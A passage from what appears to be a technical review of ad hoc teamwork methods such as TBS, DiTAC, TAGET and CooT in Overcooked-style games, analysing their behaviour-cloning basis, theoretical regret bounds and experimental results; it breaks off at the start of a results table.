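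TBS then uses reinforcement learning to train one ego policy for each cluster, and supervised learning to recognise which cluster a partner most resembles. For each cluster, it trains a recurrent network to predict which of 44 things the cluster's partners intend to do next, such as collecting an onion or delivering a dish. It trains another network on the same task using all the clusters together. During play, TBS adds up the differences between each cluster network's predictions and the general network's, and selects the policy for the cluster with the smallest total. It starts each episode with a random policy because it has nothing to compare yet.

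Ni and colleagues trained ten agents and tested with ten others that had different private rewards. TBS matched or beat a single common best response in six of seven layouts when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was limited. Its advantage in Counter Circuit grew as the training pool increased from 5 to 75 partners. Removing either the clusters or the selection step lowered performance.

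They also counted how often each method took the same action as the agent that had originally trained with the test partner. CBPR, a competing method that uses Bayesian inference to choose a specialist, matched that agent's actions more often than TBS did, but TBS had the higher average score. Cloning optimises something very close to this match rate, so the result suggests that a partner-conditioned clone shouldn't be judged by its accuracy alone.

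| Method | What represents the partner | How it identifies a newcomer | How it learns to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner label | The label itself | It has no way to do so | Supervised learning |
| Low-rank model | A strategy vector | Refits the vector to the partner's actions | Supervised learning |
| TALENTS | A cluster of similar behaviour | Compares predicted actions with actual ones | Reinforcement learning |
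| TBS | A cluster whose members work well together | Compares predictions of intent | Reinforcement learning |

### Learning the response from recordings too

A designer with recorded best responses could keep the clusters and train a policy for each one by cloning instead of reinforcement learning. The best clone for each cluster would again be the pooled mixture of responses, but only those recorded with that cluster's partners. Averaging would do no harm where the recorded responders agree, but the clone may still mix incompatible responses if the cluster's partners merely behave alike.

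*DiTAC* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) learns both the types and the responses from recordings. One network compresses a short stretch of team play into codes from a fixed set of 64 and learns to reconstruct the play from them. A second network takes the codes and the ego agent's recent history, and learns to predict the recorded action using the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary behaviour cloning. The researchers randomly hide some agents' data during training because the ego agent must infer the codes from its own observations and actions during play.

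DiTAC outperformed a similar network without the codes when playing with unseen teammates in foraging, pursuit and combat games. A version that used no reward information did about as well as the full one, so supervised learning on actions was enough here. Supplying the recent team history without the codes worked in the foraging game, but in the harder games it did worse than leaving the history out.

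However, these results may have little to do with lasting preferences. A history of one time step worked about as well as five, which suggests that the codes mostly describe the immediate situation. The encoder also receives the ego agent's own past actions during play, so latching is possible again.

*Ad Hoc Teamwork via Offline Goal-Based Decision Transformers* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents TAGET, a method that also learns from a fixed dataset but uses the recorded rewards. It builds on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict each recorded action from the preceding history and the reward still to come. During play, the designer specifies a high return, and the model produces actions that were associated with high returns in the data.

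Asking for the maximum return would not help the lever clone. Every recorded responder scored 1 on every pull, so the mixture would stay at 70% L and 30% R. TAGET instead predicts the remaining reward and a sub-goal based on the current teammates, and updates both as their behaviour changes. The highest possible return can differ widely between partners, so the expected reward could help identify the partner.

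Chan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with TAGET's, later used TAGET as a baseline in their own version of Overcooked. With a group of four unseen test policies, TAGET had an average return of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for a diffusion policy trained by cloning. With a group of eight, the figures were 0.63 and 0.24. CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method that doesn't treat teammates specially, scored 0.64 with the first group and 0.46 with the second. TAGET's lead over cloning is large, but its use of rewards may account for part of it, since CQL also uses rewards and outscored TAGET with the first group.

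## Can a record of earlier episodes replace knowledge of the partner?

The methods in the last section compress a partner into a label, a vector or a cluster. CooT (Coordination Transformer) skips that step. Its network takes the current state and up to five earlier episodes with the current partner as input, and chooses an action without explicitly predicting the partner's type.

### How CooT builds a training example

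Wang, Chuang and colleagues start with the 36 pairs of partners and responders described earlier, and build each training example in four steps:

1. Choose a pair $i$ and sample five episodes of its play. These form the context $C$, which holds the state, the responder's action and the shared reward at each time step.
2. Choose a *query state* $s$, the state for which the network must pick an action.
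3. Label it with $\hat a = \pi_i^{br}(s)$, the action that pair $i$'s responder takes there.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss $-\log \pi(\hat a \mid s, C)$.

Each pair supplies 125 contexts with 70 query states each, which makes 315,000 examples per kitchen. The network is a small four-layer transformer that reads the context and then the query state. During training, the designers randomly hide some of the older episodes, so the network also learns to act on a short or empty record.

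The loss in step 4 is the cloning loss with a larger input. The context includes rewards, but nothing in training pushes the network towards actions that earn more. CooT is therefore a form of behaviour cloning in the sense used so far, although Wang, Chuang and colleagues use that name only for their baselines.

### Where the query states come from

If the query state were the next state in the last recorded game, the network could predict the responder's action without learning anything about partners. For example, a cook who has carried an onion three steps towards the pot will probably take a fourth, whoever the partner is. Drawing the query state from somewhere else removes this shortcut.

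The state itself offers another shortcut, since a dish in the ego agent's hands can point to a dish-averse partner. If the designers draw query states from the games of all 36 pairs, whatever pair the context came from, the state no longer carries any information about partner $i$. The network has to get that information from the context, and the best possible network is

$$\pi(a \mid s, C) = \sum_i p(i \mid C)\, \pi_i^{br}(a \mid s).$$

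The weights now depend on $C$ alone, so they ignore the current state, which is sometimes good evidence. In the lever game with a lamp that is right 90% of the time, a plain clone earns 0.83 per pull by using the lamp. A network trained on independent query states learns to ignore the lamp, so with an empty record it pulls L 70% of the time and earns 0.58.

Independent query states also require more than recordings. Responder $i$ may never have reached a state taken from another pair's games, in which case no recording shows what it would do there. The designers therefore have to keep the trained responder and query it in that state, and, as with DAgger, the action it chooses may be poor.

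Wang, Chuang and colleagues are inconsistent about where the query states come from. In the main text and Appendix G, they draw them from the whole dataset, but in Algorithm 1 they draw them from the context $C$. Algorithm 1 never queries a responder on states met with other partners, and recorded actions would be enough for the labels. But it brings back the clue in the state. It also adds an easier shortcut, because the context contains the query state and the action the responder took there, so the network can look up the answer among about 1,000 recorded steps. If they ran Algorithm 1 as written, their experiments lacked the safeguard they emphasise.

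### Playing with a new partner

CooT's context has five slots for records of earlier episodes, all empty when it starts playing with a new partner. In the first episode, its input is only the current state and a few preceding ones, so it plays much like a memoryless clone. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, but the record of each finished episode fills one slot. After five episodes, each new record replaces the oldest.

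CooT adds an episode to its context only after the episode ends, so if a partner refuses to touch a dish early in a game, CooT can hardly use that fact until the next game. A recurrent clone can use the whole current episode but retains none of it afterwards. If it kept its memory between episodes, it would have information comparable to CooT's, plus the current game, without needing a transformer.

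### Ten rounds of the lever game

The original lever game can show how much a record of earlier episodes helps if each pull counts as its own episode. The ego agent plays ten rounds with the same partner and sees the partner's lever after each one.

| Policy | First round | Each later round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless clone | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| Always S | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Clone with a record of earlier rounds | 0.58 | 1 | 9.58 |
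| Best policy with the same record | 0.80 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Agent told who the partner is | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A recurrent clone that loses its memory after every round would also score 5.8. Keeping the record closes 90% of the gap between the memoryless clone and an agent that knows its partner. The rest of the gap comes entirely from the first round.

The figure of 9.58 depends on the assumption that the clone uses its *partner's* lever in the record, which the training data cannot support. In the training contexts, the responder always pulled the same lever as its partner, so a network that uses the ego agent's lever instead predicts the labels equally well. In play, that network would choose a random lever in the first round and copy that choice from the record in the remaining nine, for an average total of 5.8. Both networks reach the same training loss, and more recordings of the same kind would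 not change that.

### The argument that errors shrink

Wang, Chuang and colleagues expect CooT to suffer less than cloning from errors that build up, partly because it trains on query states detached from any trajectory. This distinguishes CooT from a recurrent clone, but a plain clone also treats every recorded state as a separate example. If the designers queried responders on other pairs' states, CooT would have wider coverage. They acknowledge that errors can still build up within an episode.

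As their second reason, they argue that information about the partner grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$, while the total loss from errors grows only like $\sqrt{K}$. The average loss per episode would then fall like $1/\sqrt{K}$. They take the $\sqrt{K}$ from *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), the model CooT is based on.

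DPT trains on many tasks, learning to predict the optimal action in a query state from a record of play in the same task. CooT uses partners in place of tasks, which makes sense because a fixed partner acts as part of the environment. Lee and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions DPT behaves exactly like *posterior sampling*, a known method for learning an unfamiliar task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) breaks this behaviour into three implicit steps: form a belief about the task from the record, draw one task at random from that belief, and follow the optimal policy for it. Thompson sampling, which appeared earlier, is the version of posterior sampling for choosing among levers or slot machines.

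The result about errors concerns *regret*, the total return lost over $K$ episodes compared with the optimal policy for the task. Suppose that an episode lasts $H$ steps, that there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. Then Lee and colleagues bound DPT's average regret by

$$\widetilde{O}\left(c\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\right),$$

where the notation hides constants and logarithmic factors, and $c$ limits how much more common any task can be in testing than in training. A partner that could never have occurred in training has no finite $c$.

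The bound implies that average regret falls like $1/\sqrt{K}$, but not that information grows in proportion to $K$. For a fixed partner from a finite list, information cannot keep growing, because it can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty about the partner. That uncertainty is 0.61 nats in the lever game, which is also the loss caused by the missing label, and 3.6 nats with 36 equally likely partners. The argument doesn't depend on proportional growth, since the $\sqrt{K}$ bound would be enough if it applied.

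Even where it applies, the bound is too loose to be useful over a few dozen games. An agent can't lose more than $HK$ in total. With 200 steps per episode, six actions and $c = 1$, the bound falls below that trivial limit only after about $1{,}200\,S^2$ episodes, ignoring the hidden factors. For a kitchen with just 1,000 states, that is over a billion episodes, whereas Wang, Chuang and colleagues test each partner for 50. Lee and colleagues note that a short list of known tasks could give a tighter bound, so real learning may be much faster.

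### Who chose the actions in the record?

CooT breaks one of the proof's central conditions. Lee and colleagues require training contexts to be *compliant*, meaning that each action in a context may depend on what the player had seen so far but not on hidden knowledge of the task. Random play and play by an algorithm that is still learning the task both satisfy this condition. For the regret bound, they assume that the context's states and actions are sampled uniformly at random.

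The proof needs this condition because a network trained on recorded contexts also uses the *actions* in them as evidence about the task. If the player who chose them did not know the task, that evidence is the same for every task and cancels. CooT's training contexts come from responders each trained for one partner, so the factor $\pi_i^{br}(a \mid s)$ remains. This factor causes latching within an episode, and here it carries over from one episode to the next.

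The damage can be large in the noisy lever game, where responders match their partner on 95% of pulls and reports of the partner's lever are right 80% of the time. Suppose an episode lasts ten pulls and the partner is B. In the first episode, when the record is empty, the clone typically pulls L seven times, and eight of the ten reports show R. Those reports should leave the agent favouring B by more than 1,700 to 1. But the clone also treats its own seven pulls of L as an informed responder's choices, so it enters the second episode favouring A by about 74 to 1. Independent query states do not prevent this, because they leave the actions in the context unchanged.

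Lee and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect in experiments with five-armed slot machines. They trained a second model on contexts that contained extra pulls of the best arm, and they state that such contexts violate their condition. This model behaved like a cautious rule that favours well-tried arms, while the original model behaved like Thompson sampling. Favouring the arms that appear often makes sense if an expert produced the record, but not if the model did.

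As with latching within an episode, the damage in a kitchen may be small if the responders mostly act alike, and 1,000 steps of a partner's behaviour could outweigh the false evidence. CooT's scores in the next section suggest that it often adapts, but the violation removes the theoretical guarantee.

### Contexts the network has rarely seen

Compliance makes the ideal network correct, but a real network can still fit badly on contexts that were rare in training. A skilled learner may regularly produce a ten-step sequence that a player choosing among six actions at random would produce about once in 60 million tries. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a guarantee that weakens as the ratio between these two probabilities grows. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, point out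 that the ratio can grow exponentially with the length of play.

Their remedy resembles DAgger. After an initial phase with contexts from a fixed policy, two thirds of the new contexts come from the transformer's own play, still labelled with the optimal action. In an example run, this mixed phase began after 50 of 130 training rounds, and the run did better than training that used the fixed policy throughout. CooT's designers could do the same with the partners and responders they have. This would also restore compliance, as long as the remaining contexts came from agents that did not know their partner either.

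### Three more assumptions

Lee and colleagues also assume that the network receives its own history from the current episode. Posterior sampling draws one task and keeps it until the episode ends, but a network without that history in effect draws again at every step. With the history, the network treats its earlier moves as an expert's and continues in the same way. This helps within an episode because half of one plan followed by half of another may deliver no soup. Any resulting error in the belief is temporary, since the belief is correct again once the episode has moved into a compliant record. CooT receives a few recent states but not the actions it took in them.

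The regret bound also assumes a record of every earlier episode, but CooT keeps only five. In the noisy lever game with one pull per episode, an agent with the correct belief guesses its partner wrongly 30% of the time at first and 6% of the time after five reports. If it can keep only five reports, its error rate stays at 6%. Total regret then grows in proportion to $K$ and the average never reaches zero, so the bound doesn't hold. A short record still has practical merits, since five long Overcooked episodes may hold all the evidence an agent needs, and keeping fewer episodes makes it easier to adjust when a different partner takes over.

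Wang, Chuang and colleagues cite CooT's improvement over roughly its first 15 episodes to support their argument. The record is full by the start of the sixth episode, so any later gain can't come from having more episodes to read. A likelier explanation is that CooT plays each episode a little better than the last, which makes its record more like the expert play in its training contexts.

The last assumption is that the trained network fits the training distribution exactly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained DPT models behave as the theorem predicts in slot-machine games. A posterior sampler should act the same way after two records that contain equivalent evidence, such as the same rewards in a different order. Each test used 5,000 such pairs, and in every test DPT's action probabilities shifted systematically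 between the two records in a pair.

Their other test has a model simulate its own future and checks whether its belief stays the same on average, as a consistent belief should. In the noisy lever game, a report of L raises the belief in A from 70% to 90% and a report of R lowers it to 37%, but the average weighted by the probability of each report is still 70%. DPT predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. One failed every version of this test and the other failed all but two. Yet in some games a variant lost barely more reward than Thompson sampling. With 5,000 samples a test can detect very small deviations, so these results refute the exact equivalence but don't show that the models play badly.

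### Why the clone never tests its partner

In a kitchen, an agent could put a dish within its partner's reach and wait to see whether the partner picks it up. Best responders have no reason to run such tests, so neither the recordings nor the labels contain them.

A longer record doesn't help. It changes how much weight each responder gets, but it can't introduce an action that none of them uses.

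Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that DPT explores as well as algorithms designed for the purpose, while Jing and colleagues write that DPT does "not learn to explore". The two statements are compatible because DPT's exploration is a by-product of uncertainty. When the task is uncertain, DPT chooses at random among actions that are optimal for *some* possible task, and the results help identify the actual one. This exploration also depends on the training loss. Wang, Pan and colleagues show that a model trained with squared error deterministically outputs the average of the candidate actions. In some problems it therefore never gathers the evidence it needs, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

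Exploring by accident can be slow. Suppose there are 36 equally likely partners, each with a different favourite lever, and the ego agent sees only its score. An extra lever Q always scores 0 but reveals the partner's favourite. An agent that starts by pulling Q loses one round. A clone never pulls Q, so even with the correct belief it tries the other levers one by one and misses 17.5 times on average before it finds the right one. This is consistent with the regret bound, because the clone eventually finds the lever and then stops losing.

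The clone would never find the right lever if its own pulls revealed nothing. Consider a version of the two-partner game in which the scores are hidden and only Q shows the partner's lever. Over ten rounds, pulling Q once and the right lever thereafter earns 9, always pulling S earns 8, and the clone earns 5.8 because its record never contains evidence about the partner. A kitchen where walls hide the partner could come close to this case.

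Teaching an agent to probe its partner requires a different reward or a different demonstrator. PACE, a reinforcement learning method that Wang, Chuang and colleagues adapted as a baseline, adds a training bonus for interactions that help a classifier identify the partner. Algorithm Distillation, which Jing and colleagues test alongside DPT, is still a cloning method, but it copies a reinforcement learning agent's entire history with a teammate, from random play to expertise. That agent learned by trial and error to play with its teammate, so its history can include exploration for a clone to copy.

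## What did the direct comparison with behaviour cloning find?

CooT's training violates several conditions of the theory behind it, so only experiments can show how well it works. Wang, Chuang and colleagues trained CooT and a plain clone on recordings of the same 36 pairs in each kitchen, and added a recurrent clone, BC-RNN. They trained each method with three random seeds, then had it play 50 episodes of 200 steps with every test partner. The multi-recipe ring had 15 test partners and every other kitchen had 10, none of whom the agents had met before.

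The remaining two methods in the main comparison use reinforcement learning. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) trains with partners that have hidden preferences, while Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) rewards variety among its training partners. Both are designed to produce a single best response to their whole training population.

To choose test partners, Wang, Chuang and colleagues followed the method in *ZSC-Eval*, which is to count events such as dish pick-ups in the play of each partner's best responder, then look for a set of partners whose best responders differ as much as possible. This deliberately makes the comparison with cloning hard for any agent that plays the same way with every partner.

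### Five kitchens

The table gives BR-prox, with the average return in brackets. Values marked ≈ are estimates from BC's returns and its overall score, which is the plain average of the five kitchens.

| Kitchen | BC | MEP | HSP | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ≈0.31 (26.2) | 0.47 (40.3) | 0.49 (41.1) | 0.47 (38.3) |
| Coordination Ring Multi-recipe | ≈0.10 (9.0) | 0.19 (16.6) | 0.33 (29.4) | 0.50 (46.0) |
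| Counter Circuit | ≈0.12 (10.8) | 0.02 (1.9) | 0.23 (21.4) | 0.30 (28.3) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | ≈0.53 | 0.61 (127.4) | 0.63 (134.0) | 0.62 (129.5) |
| Bothway Coordination | 0.94 | 0.20 (22.8) | 0.53 (55.0) | 0.96 (101.9) |
| Overall | 0.40 | 0.30 (41.8) | 0.44 (56.2) | 0.57 (68.8) |

CooT has the best overall score, but its lead varies widely between layouts. In Bothway Coordination, a clone given no information about its partner does almost as well as CooT and far better than HSP. In that layout the partner cannot deliver soup, but the ego agent can reach everything it needs to make and serve it. Much the same response therefore works with every partner, so averaging the responders hurts performance little. Wang, Chuang and colleagues likewise say that BC works in simple layouts where the agents can act independently.

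Two thirds of CooT's overall lead over HSP comes from one kitchen, Bothway Coordination. Without it, CooT averages 0.47, HSP 0.42 and BC about 0.27. BC has no memory but also beats HSP in Bothway Coordination, so CooT's lead there is weak evidence that knowing the partner helps.

HSP scored well below the clone there, which points to a training problem, because a true common best response to these test partners would earn at least as much as the clone. Either HSP's training population was unsuitable or reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy. A variant of HSP trained only on the reward for deliveries returned 42 ± 37 in this kitchen, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. The standard version also receives bonuses for intermediate steps early in training. Removing those bonuses lowered HSP's overall BR-prox from 0.44 to 0.25 and MEP's from 0.30 to 0.19. A clone avoids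 this difficulty because the responders it copies have already learned to deliver soup.

In the multi-recipe ring, by contrast, CooT earns five times as much as BC, and this kitchen alone accounts for nearly half of CooT's overall lead. BC's return here is 9.0 per episode, less than half the value of one 20-point soup. A soup that contains an onion earns 20 points if it has three ingredients and 10 if it has two. Anything else, such as three tomatoes, loses the team 10 points. Some partners have a private penalty for putting onions in a pot, so the ego agent has to add one. Others dislike tomatoes or prefer soups of a particular size. A clone that averages over the responders to all these partners can easily add the wrong ingredient.

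BC-RNN returned 22.0 in the same kitchen, more than twice as much as BC, perhaps because the first few ingredients reveal which recipe the partner favours. But its overall BR-prox was 0.42, against 0.40 for BC. The gain in the multi-recipe ring is enough to explain the whole difference, so memory within an episode gave essentially no average benefit in the other four kitchens.

In the plain ring, HSP and MEP match CooT. Wang, Chuang and colleagues repeated this test with two more sets of partners, chosen at random rather than for the diversity of their best responses.

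| Partners in Coordination Ring | BC | MEP | HSP | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for diversity | 26.2 ± 1.8 | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 38.3 ± 3.7 |
| Random set 1 | 30.8 ± 1.5 | 36.6 ± 6.2 | 46.5 ± 1.6 | 46.0 ± 4.1 |
| Random set 2 | 33.8 ± 2.0 | 38.1 ± 2.1 | 36.1 ± 2.6 | 47.3 ± 12.9 |

The gap between CooT and BC stays between 12 and 15 points, which fits the paper's description of the relative performance as stable, but CooT and HSP swap ranks. BC did better with the random partners, as one would expect if the original set was unusually demanding for a single response.

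The average also depends on which kitchens it includes. *ZSC-Eval* found that methods differ little on Asymmetric Advantages, because even self-play does well there, and differ much more clearly when recipes are added. CooT's results fit this pattern.

### Football

Wang, Chuang and colleagues also tested the methods in a simulated football game in which three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper. The ego agent controls one attacker, and the other two have private preferences for passing, shooting or keeping the ball. CooT scored 2.50 goals per episode, compared with 1.97 for BC, 1.46 for HSP and 1.11 for MEP.

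BC therefore beat both reinforcement learning methods, as it did in Bothway Coordination. HSP and MEP can do well in the same scenario, since they reached about 80% of the best-response return with the football partners in *ZSC-Eval*. But *ZSC-Eval* used its own set of partners, so the two results can't be compared directly. In the CooT study, copying specialists produced a better footballer than training a generalist, even though the cloned policy had no information about its teammates beyond the current state.

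### How much does the context contribute?

CooT's score in its first episode with each partner shows how well it plays without a record of earlier games with that partner. Wang, Chuang and colleagues report these scores in a comparison with GAMMA, a method from Liang, Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). GAMMA trains a generative model on recorded play, uses it to produce a wide range of artificial partners, and trains one ego agent with them by reinforcement learning.

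In Coordination Ring, the two methods nearly tied in the first episode, with GAMMA scoring 29.8 and CooT 29.6. In Counter Circuit, CooT scored 21.3 and GAMMA 9.6. The paper also gives CooT's averages over the first five and first ten episodes, which we can use to work out the intermediate scores.

| Kitchen | BC | CooT, episode 1 | Episodes 2–5 | Episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
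| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

The two kitchens show different patterns. In the ring, CooT begins only slightly ahead of BC and gains about 12 points once it has a record to use. It averages 41.1 over ten episodes, and more than three quarters of its advantage over BC appears after the first episode, which is good evidence that the record helps.

In Counter Circuit, CooT scores about twice as much as BC before it has any record of the partner, then does not improve during the four episodes in which the record fills up. CooT averages 22.7 over ten episodes, and almost 90% of that advantage over BC is already present in episode 1. Over 50 episodes it averages 28.3, and the share is still 60%. The spread between seeds in the first episode is large, at about 6 points, but smaller than the advantage over BC.

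The ring results also show no sign of steady improvement after the first few games. The 50-episode average in the main experiment, 38.3, is slightly lower than the ten-episode average, though the difference is within the variation between seeds. In the multi-recipe ring, however, CooT's score kept rising through all 50 episodes, long after its record was full.

### What else differs between CooT and the clone?

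CooT has no earlier games to draw on in its first episode, so something else must explain why it does well there in Counter Circuit. One possible explanation is that its network is larger and better regularised than BC's, and so copies the responders more accurately in unfamiliar states. CooT is a four-layer transformer with an embedding size of 128, while BC's embedding size is 32. CooT also trains with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and with weight decay, which keeps its weights small. Both discourage a network from memorising its training data, and the listed settings for BC include neither.

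CooT also has more information than BC in the first episode, when its record of the partner is still empty, because its input includes a few preceding states. These states help it move around a narrow kitchen and give some early evidence of the partner's preferences.

The training examples may also differ. If the designers drew query states from all the pairs' games, CooT had wider coverage than BC, which learned only from what each responder did. If they followed Algorithm 1, CooT did not have this advantage.

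Wang, Chuang and colleagues ask in Appendix G whether CooT is just behaviour cloning with a transformer. Training the same transformer on the same queries, but with the context always blank, would answer this directly. Their experiment on context length comes closest to that test, but its shortest context is one episode. For Counter Circuit, the first-episode score suggests that a transformer clone with no context would keep much of CooT's advantage.

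### What the network needs in the record

In Coordination Ring, CooT scored 33.9 when it could use one earlier episode, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang, Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to outdated episodes, since CooT's play changes as it adapts. That is plausible, but CooT's scores in this kitchen vary by about 4 or 5 points between seeds, so the peak at five may be partly chance.

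The order of events within the record has a clearer effect. The designers tried shuffling the training contexts because Lee and colleagues had found this useful for the model that CooT is based on. Shuffling individual steps lowered the return from 37.5 to 29.4, about what CooT gets with no record. Shuffling blocks of 20 steps gave a return of 38.3. Both versions contain the same individual states, actions and rewards, so the network seems to rely on short sequences of behaviour.

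CooT also needs varied training data, but so does BC.

| Training data in Coordination Ring | BC | CooT |
|---|---|---|
| 36 partners, up to 250 episodes each | 26.2 | 38.3 |
| 24 partners | 21.5 | 33.7 |
| 12 partners | 15.3 | 29.1 |
| Up to 200 episodes per partner | 23.7 | 29.7 |
| Up to 150 episodes per partner | 17.8 | 27.4 |

Wang, Chuang and colleagues point out that cutting the number of training partners from 36 to 12 lowers CooT's return by 24% and BC's by 42%. In points, the losses are similar, at 9 for CooT and 11 for BC. Cutting the number of episodes lowers CooT's return by 11 points and BC's by 8. CooT looks more robust in percentage terms mainly because it starts from a higher score. CooT trained with 12 partners did slightly better than BC trained with 36.

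BC's return rose by 70% as the number of partners tripled, even though each added responder can bring another conflicting answer to average. Conflict between responders is evidently not BC's only problem in this kitchen, and more examples of competent play in more situations can outweigh the extra averaging. The amount of data also tripled, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety or quantity made the difference.

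The designers also replaced the partner without warning and report that CooT readjusted without any change to its weights. Until the former partner drops out of CooT's record after five episodes, the record contains a mix of two partners, which never happened in training.

### Agents that infer a type

CooT beat several methods that build an explicit representation of the partner. The simplest is PLASTIC, which here chose a training responder according to which training partner the newcomer most resembled. It scored 19.4 in Coordination Ring, about half of CooT's 38.3 and less than even the plain clone. Wang, Chuang and colleagues conclude that choosing from a fixed list of responders is too restrictive when the newcomer isn't one of the training partners. Their cross-pairing test supports this, since training responders did badly with test partners. CooT learned from the same kind of responders,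 but it can follow one in one state and another in the next.

HSP-meta adds partner information to HSP. An encoder compresses the previous games into a vector, which the ego agent receives along with its observation. The encoder learns by reconstructing the games from the vector. HSP-meta's overall BR-prox was 0.29, compared with 0.44 for plain HSP. The paper's explanation is that reconstruction is the wrong training objective, because a vector can reproduce most of a game while losing the small details that distinguish partners.

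This can only be part of the reason. If the vector were merely uninformative, the agent could learn to ignore it and play about as well as HSP. The large drops in Bothway Coordination (0.53 to 0.20) and Counter Circuit (0.23 to 0.03) suggest that the extra input made reinforcement learning harder. Wang, Chuang and colleagues compared seven configurations, and the best one raised BR-prox in Coordination Ring from 0.35 to 0.44 but lowered it in the multi-recipe ring from 0.34 to 0.06.

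Wang, Chuang and colleagues built their version of PACE by adding the original's partner classifier and exploration bonus to HSP-meta, so it shares HSP-meta's weaknesses. Its scores stayed mostly flat over the 50 episodes and sometimes fell below plain HSP's. The researchers argue that matching new partners to known ones fails when the new partners behave differently from them.

The original PACE did much better in its own test. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the encoder together with the policy, using both the game's reward and the classifier. In its version of Overcooked, the partner touches only the ingredients and dishes it prefers, and a wall hides part of the kitchen. The ego agent has to go to the other side of the wall to learn its partner's preferences. With nine new partners, PACE succeeded 55% of the time over five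 episodes, compared with about 10% for the alternatives.

Those alternatives included a recurrent agent that could remember earlier episodes, but its memory helped little because it rarely explored. When Ma and colleagues removed the exploration bonus from PACE, success fell to 17%. They also changed the partner after five of ten episodes. PACE detected the change from its rewards, cleared its record of earlier episodes and still succeeded 44% of the time.

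TALENTS also shows that inferring a partner's type can work with new partners, since it outperformed GAMMA in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. The CooT experiments are therefore evidence against PLASTIC and two particular additions to HSP, but much weaker evidence against type inference in general.

Changing the agent's weights during play worked no better. Wang, Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned an agent for 50 episodes with each of nine partners. Its average return was between 28 and 30 at every learning rate except the highest, where it dropped to 22.

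### People as partners

Wang, Chuang and colleagues then asked 36 people to play in Coordination Ring with CooT, BC, HSP and MEP. Each person played eight episodes in a row with every agent, in random order. The agents looked the same except for the colour of their hats. Half of the participants ranked CooT the best partner, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

The written comments are less decisive. A language model sorted all 144 of them, and a researcher checked the results.

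| Agent | Comments describing adaptation | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 3 | 19 |
| MEP | 4 | 11 |
| HSP | 5 | 21 |
| CooT | 9 | 13 |

CooT received the most comments about adaptation, but three people also described BC as adapting. One wrote that it "acts stupid at first but learns very fast". BC has fixed weights and no memory, so it can't have learned anything. Another said that BC, HSP and CooT had all noticed the participant's habit of putting onions on the middle counter.

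In BC's case, it was probably the person who changed. Liang and colleagues point out that people compensate for a weak partner by doing more of the task themselves. A player who learns where the clone tends to walk will bump into it less often, and may think the clone has learned. In their own study of 80 people, a participant who had started leaving onions on the counter saw the agent do the same and concluded that it had learned the habit, although its weights were fixed.

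If the results for BC, HSP and MEP reflect how often people report adaptation between games that isn't there, the usual rate is about four in 36. Nine people reported adaptation with CooT, only about five more. The rankings are stronger evidence that people liked playing with CooT, but they don't show that this was because it used earlier games.

The preference may also depend on the kitchen. When people played with HSP and MEP in the *ZSC-Eval* study, MEP scored higher in Coordination Ring and HSP scored higher in Counter Circuit. Counter Circuit would have been a useful second test for CooT, because most of CooT's advantage over BC with artificial partners in that kitchen came from something other than the record.

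## Does conditioning on history work with unfamiliar kinds of partner?

Wang and colleagues tested CooT with partners it had never met, but they gave those partners hidden preferences, as they had done with most of its training partners. Jing and colleagues set a harder test with their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, which trains agents on play with partners that learned by reinforcement learning, then pairs them with partners that follow hand-written rules. Agents that could read their past play with a partner scored about the same as a cook moving at random, and they did not improve over 100 episodes. Many of the test partners gave the agents little chance to show whether they had adapted, so this result does not clearly contradict CooT's.

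### The kitchens and the partners

The benchmark uses OvercookedV2, where each cook sees only the five-by-five block of cells around it and a wrong delivery loses 20 points. In some kitchens, a cook must press a button to see the current recipe. Each press deducts 5 points and displays the recipe for ten steps.

For each kitchen, Jing and colleagues used 80 training partners, produced by Fictitious Co-Play and three other methods designed for variety. The test partners came from four families, each with five settings.

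| Family | How it plays |
|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | Acts on the recipe it believes is current, but contributes little on its own |
| Territory | Keeps mostly to one area; some settings make it block passages, hoard items or barely move |
| Assembly line | Does one job, such as fetching ingredients or serving, or switches between jobs |
| Utility-greedy | Weighs eight possible goals by value and distance, and pursues the best one |

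Agents play with these partners in six kitchens from training. A separate test uses an unfamiliar kitchen, so both the partner and the layout are new.

### Learning from a learner's history

The designers trained a separate ego agent from scratch with each training partner and recorded its progress. Algorithm Distillation (AD) clones these learning histories by training a transformer to predict the learner's next action from a window of its preceding observations, actions and rewards, which can span several episodes. Because the transformer learns to continue a record of improvement, it should also improve as its own record grows, even though its weights stay fixed.

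The benchmark's version of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) takes its context from the same histories but predicts the action that the finished ego agent would choose. It receives the current observation and a record of completed episodes, while AD's record also includes the current episode.

### Scores close to random play

The table shows returns averaged over all partner families and kitchens. AMAGO-Offline is another sequence model. It learns from the same recordings but is trained to maximise reward instead of copying actions.

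| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO-Offline | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
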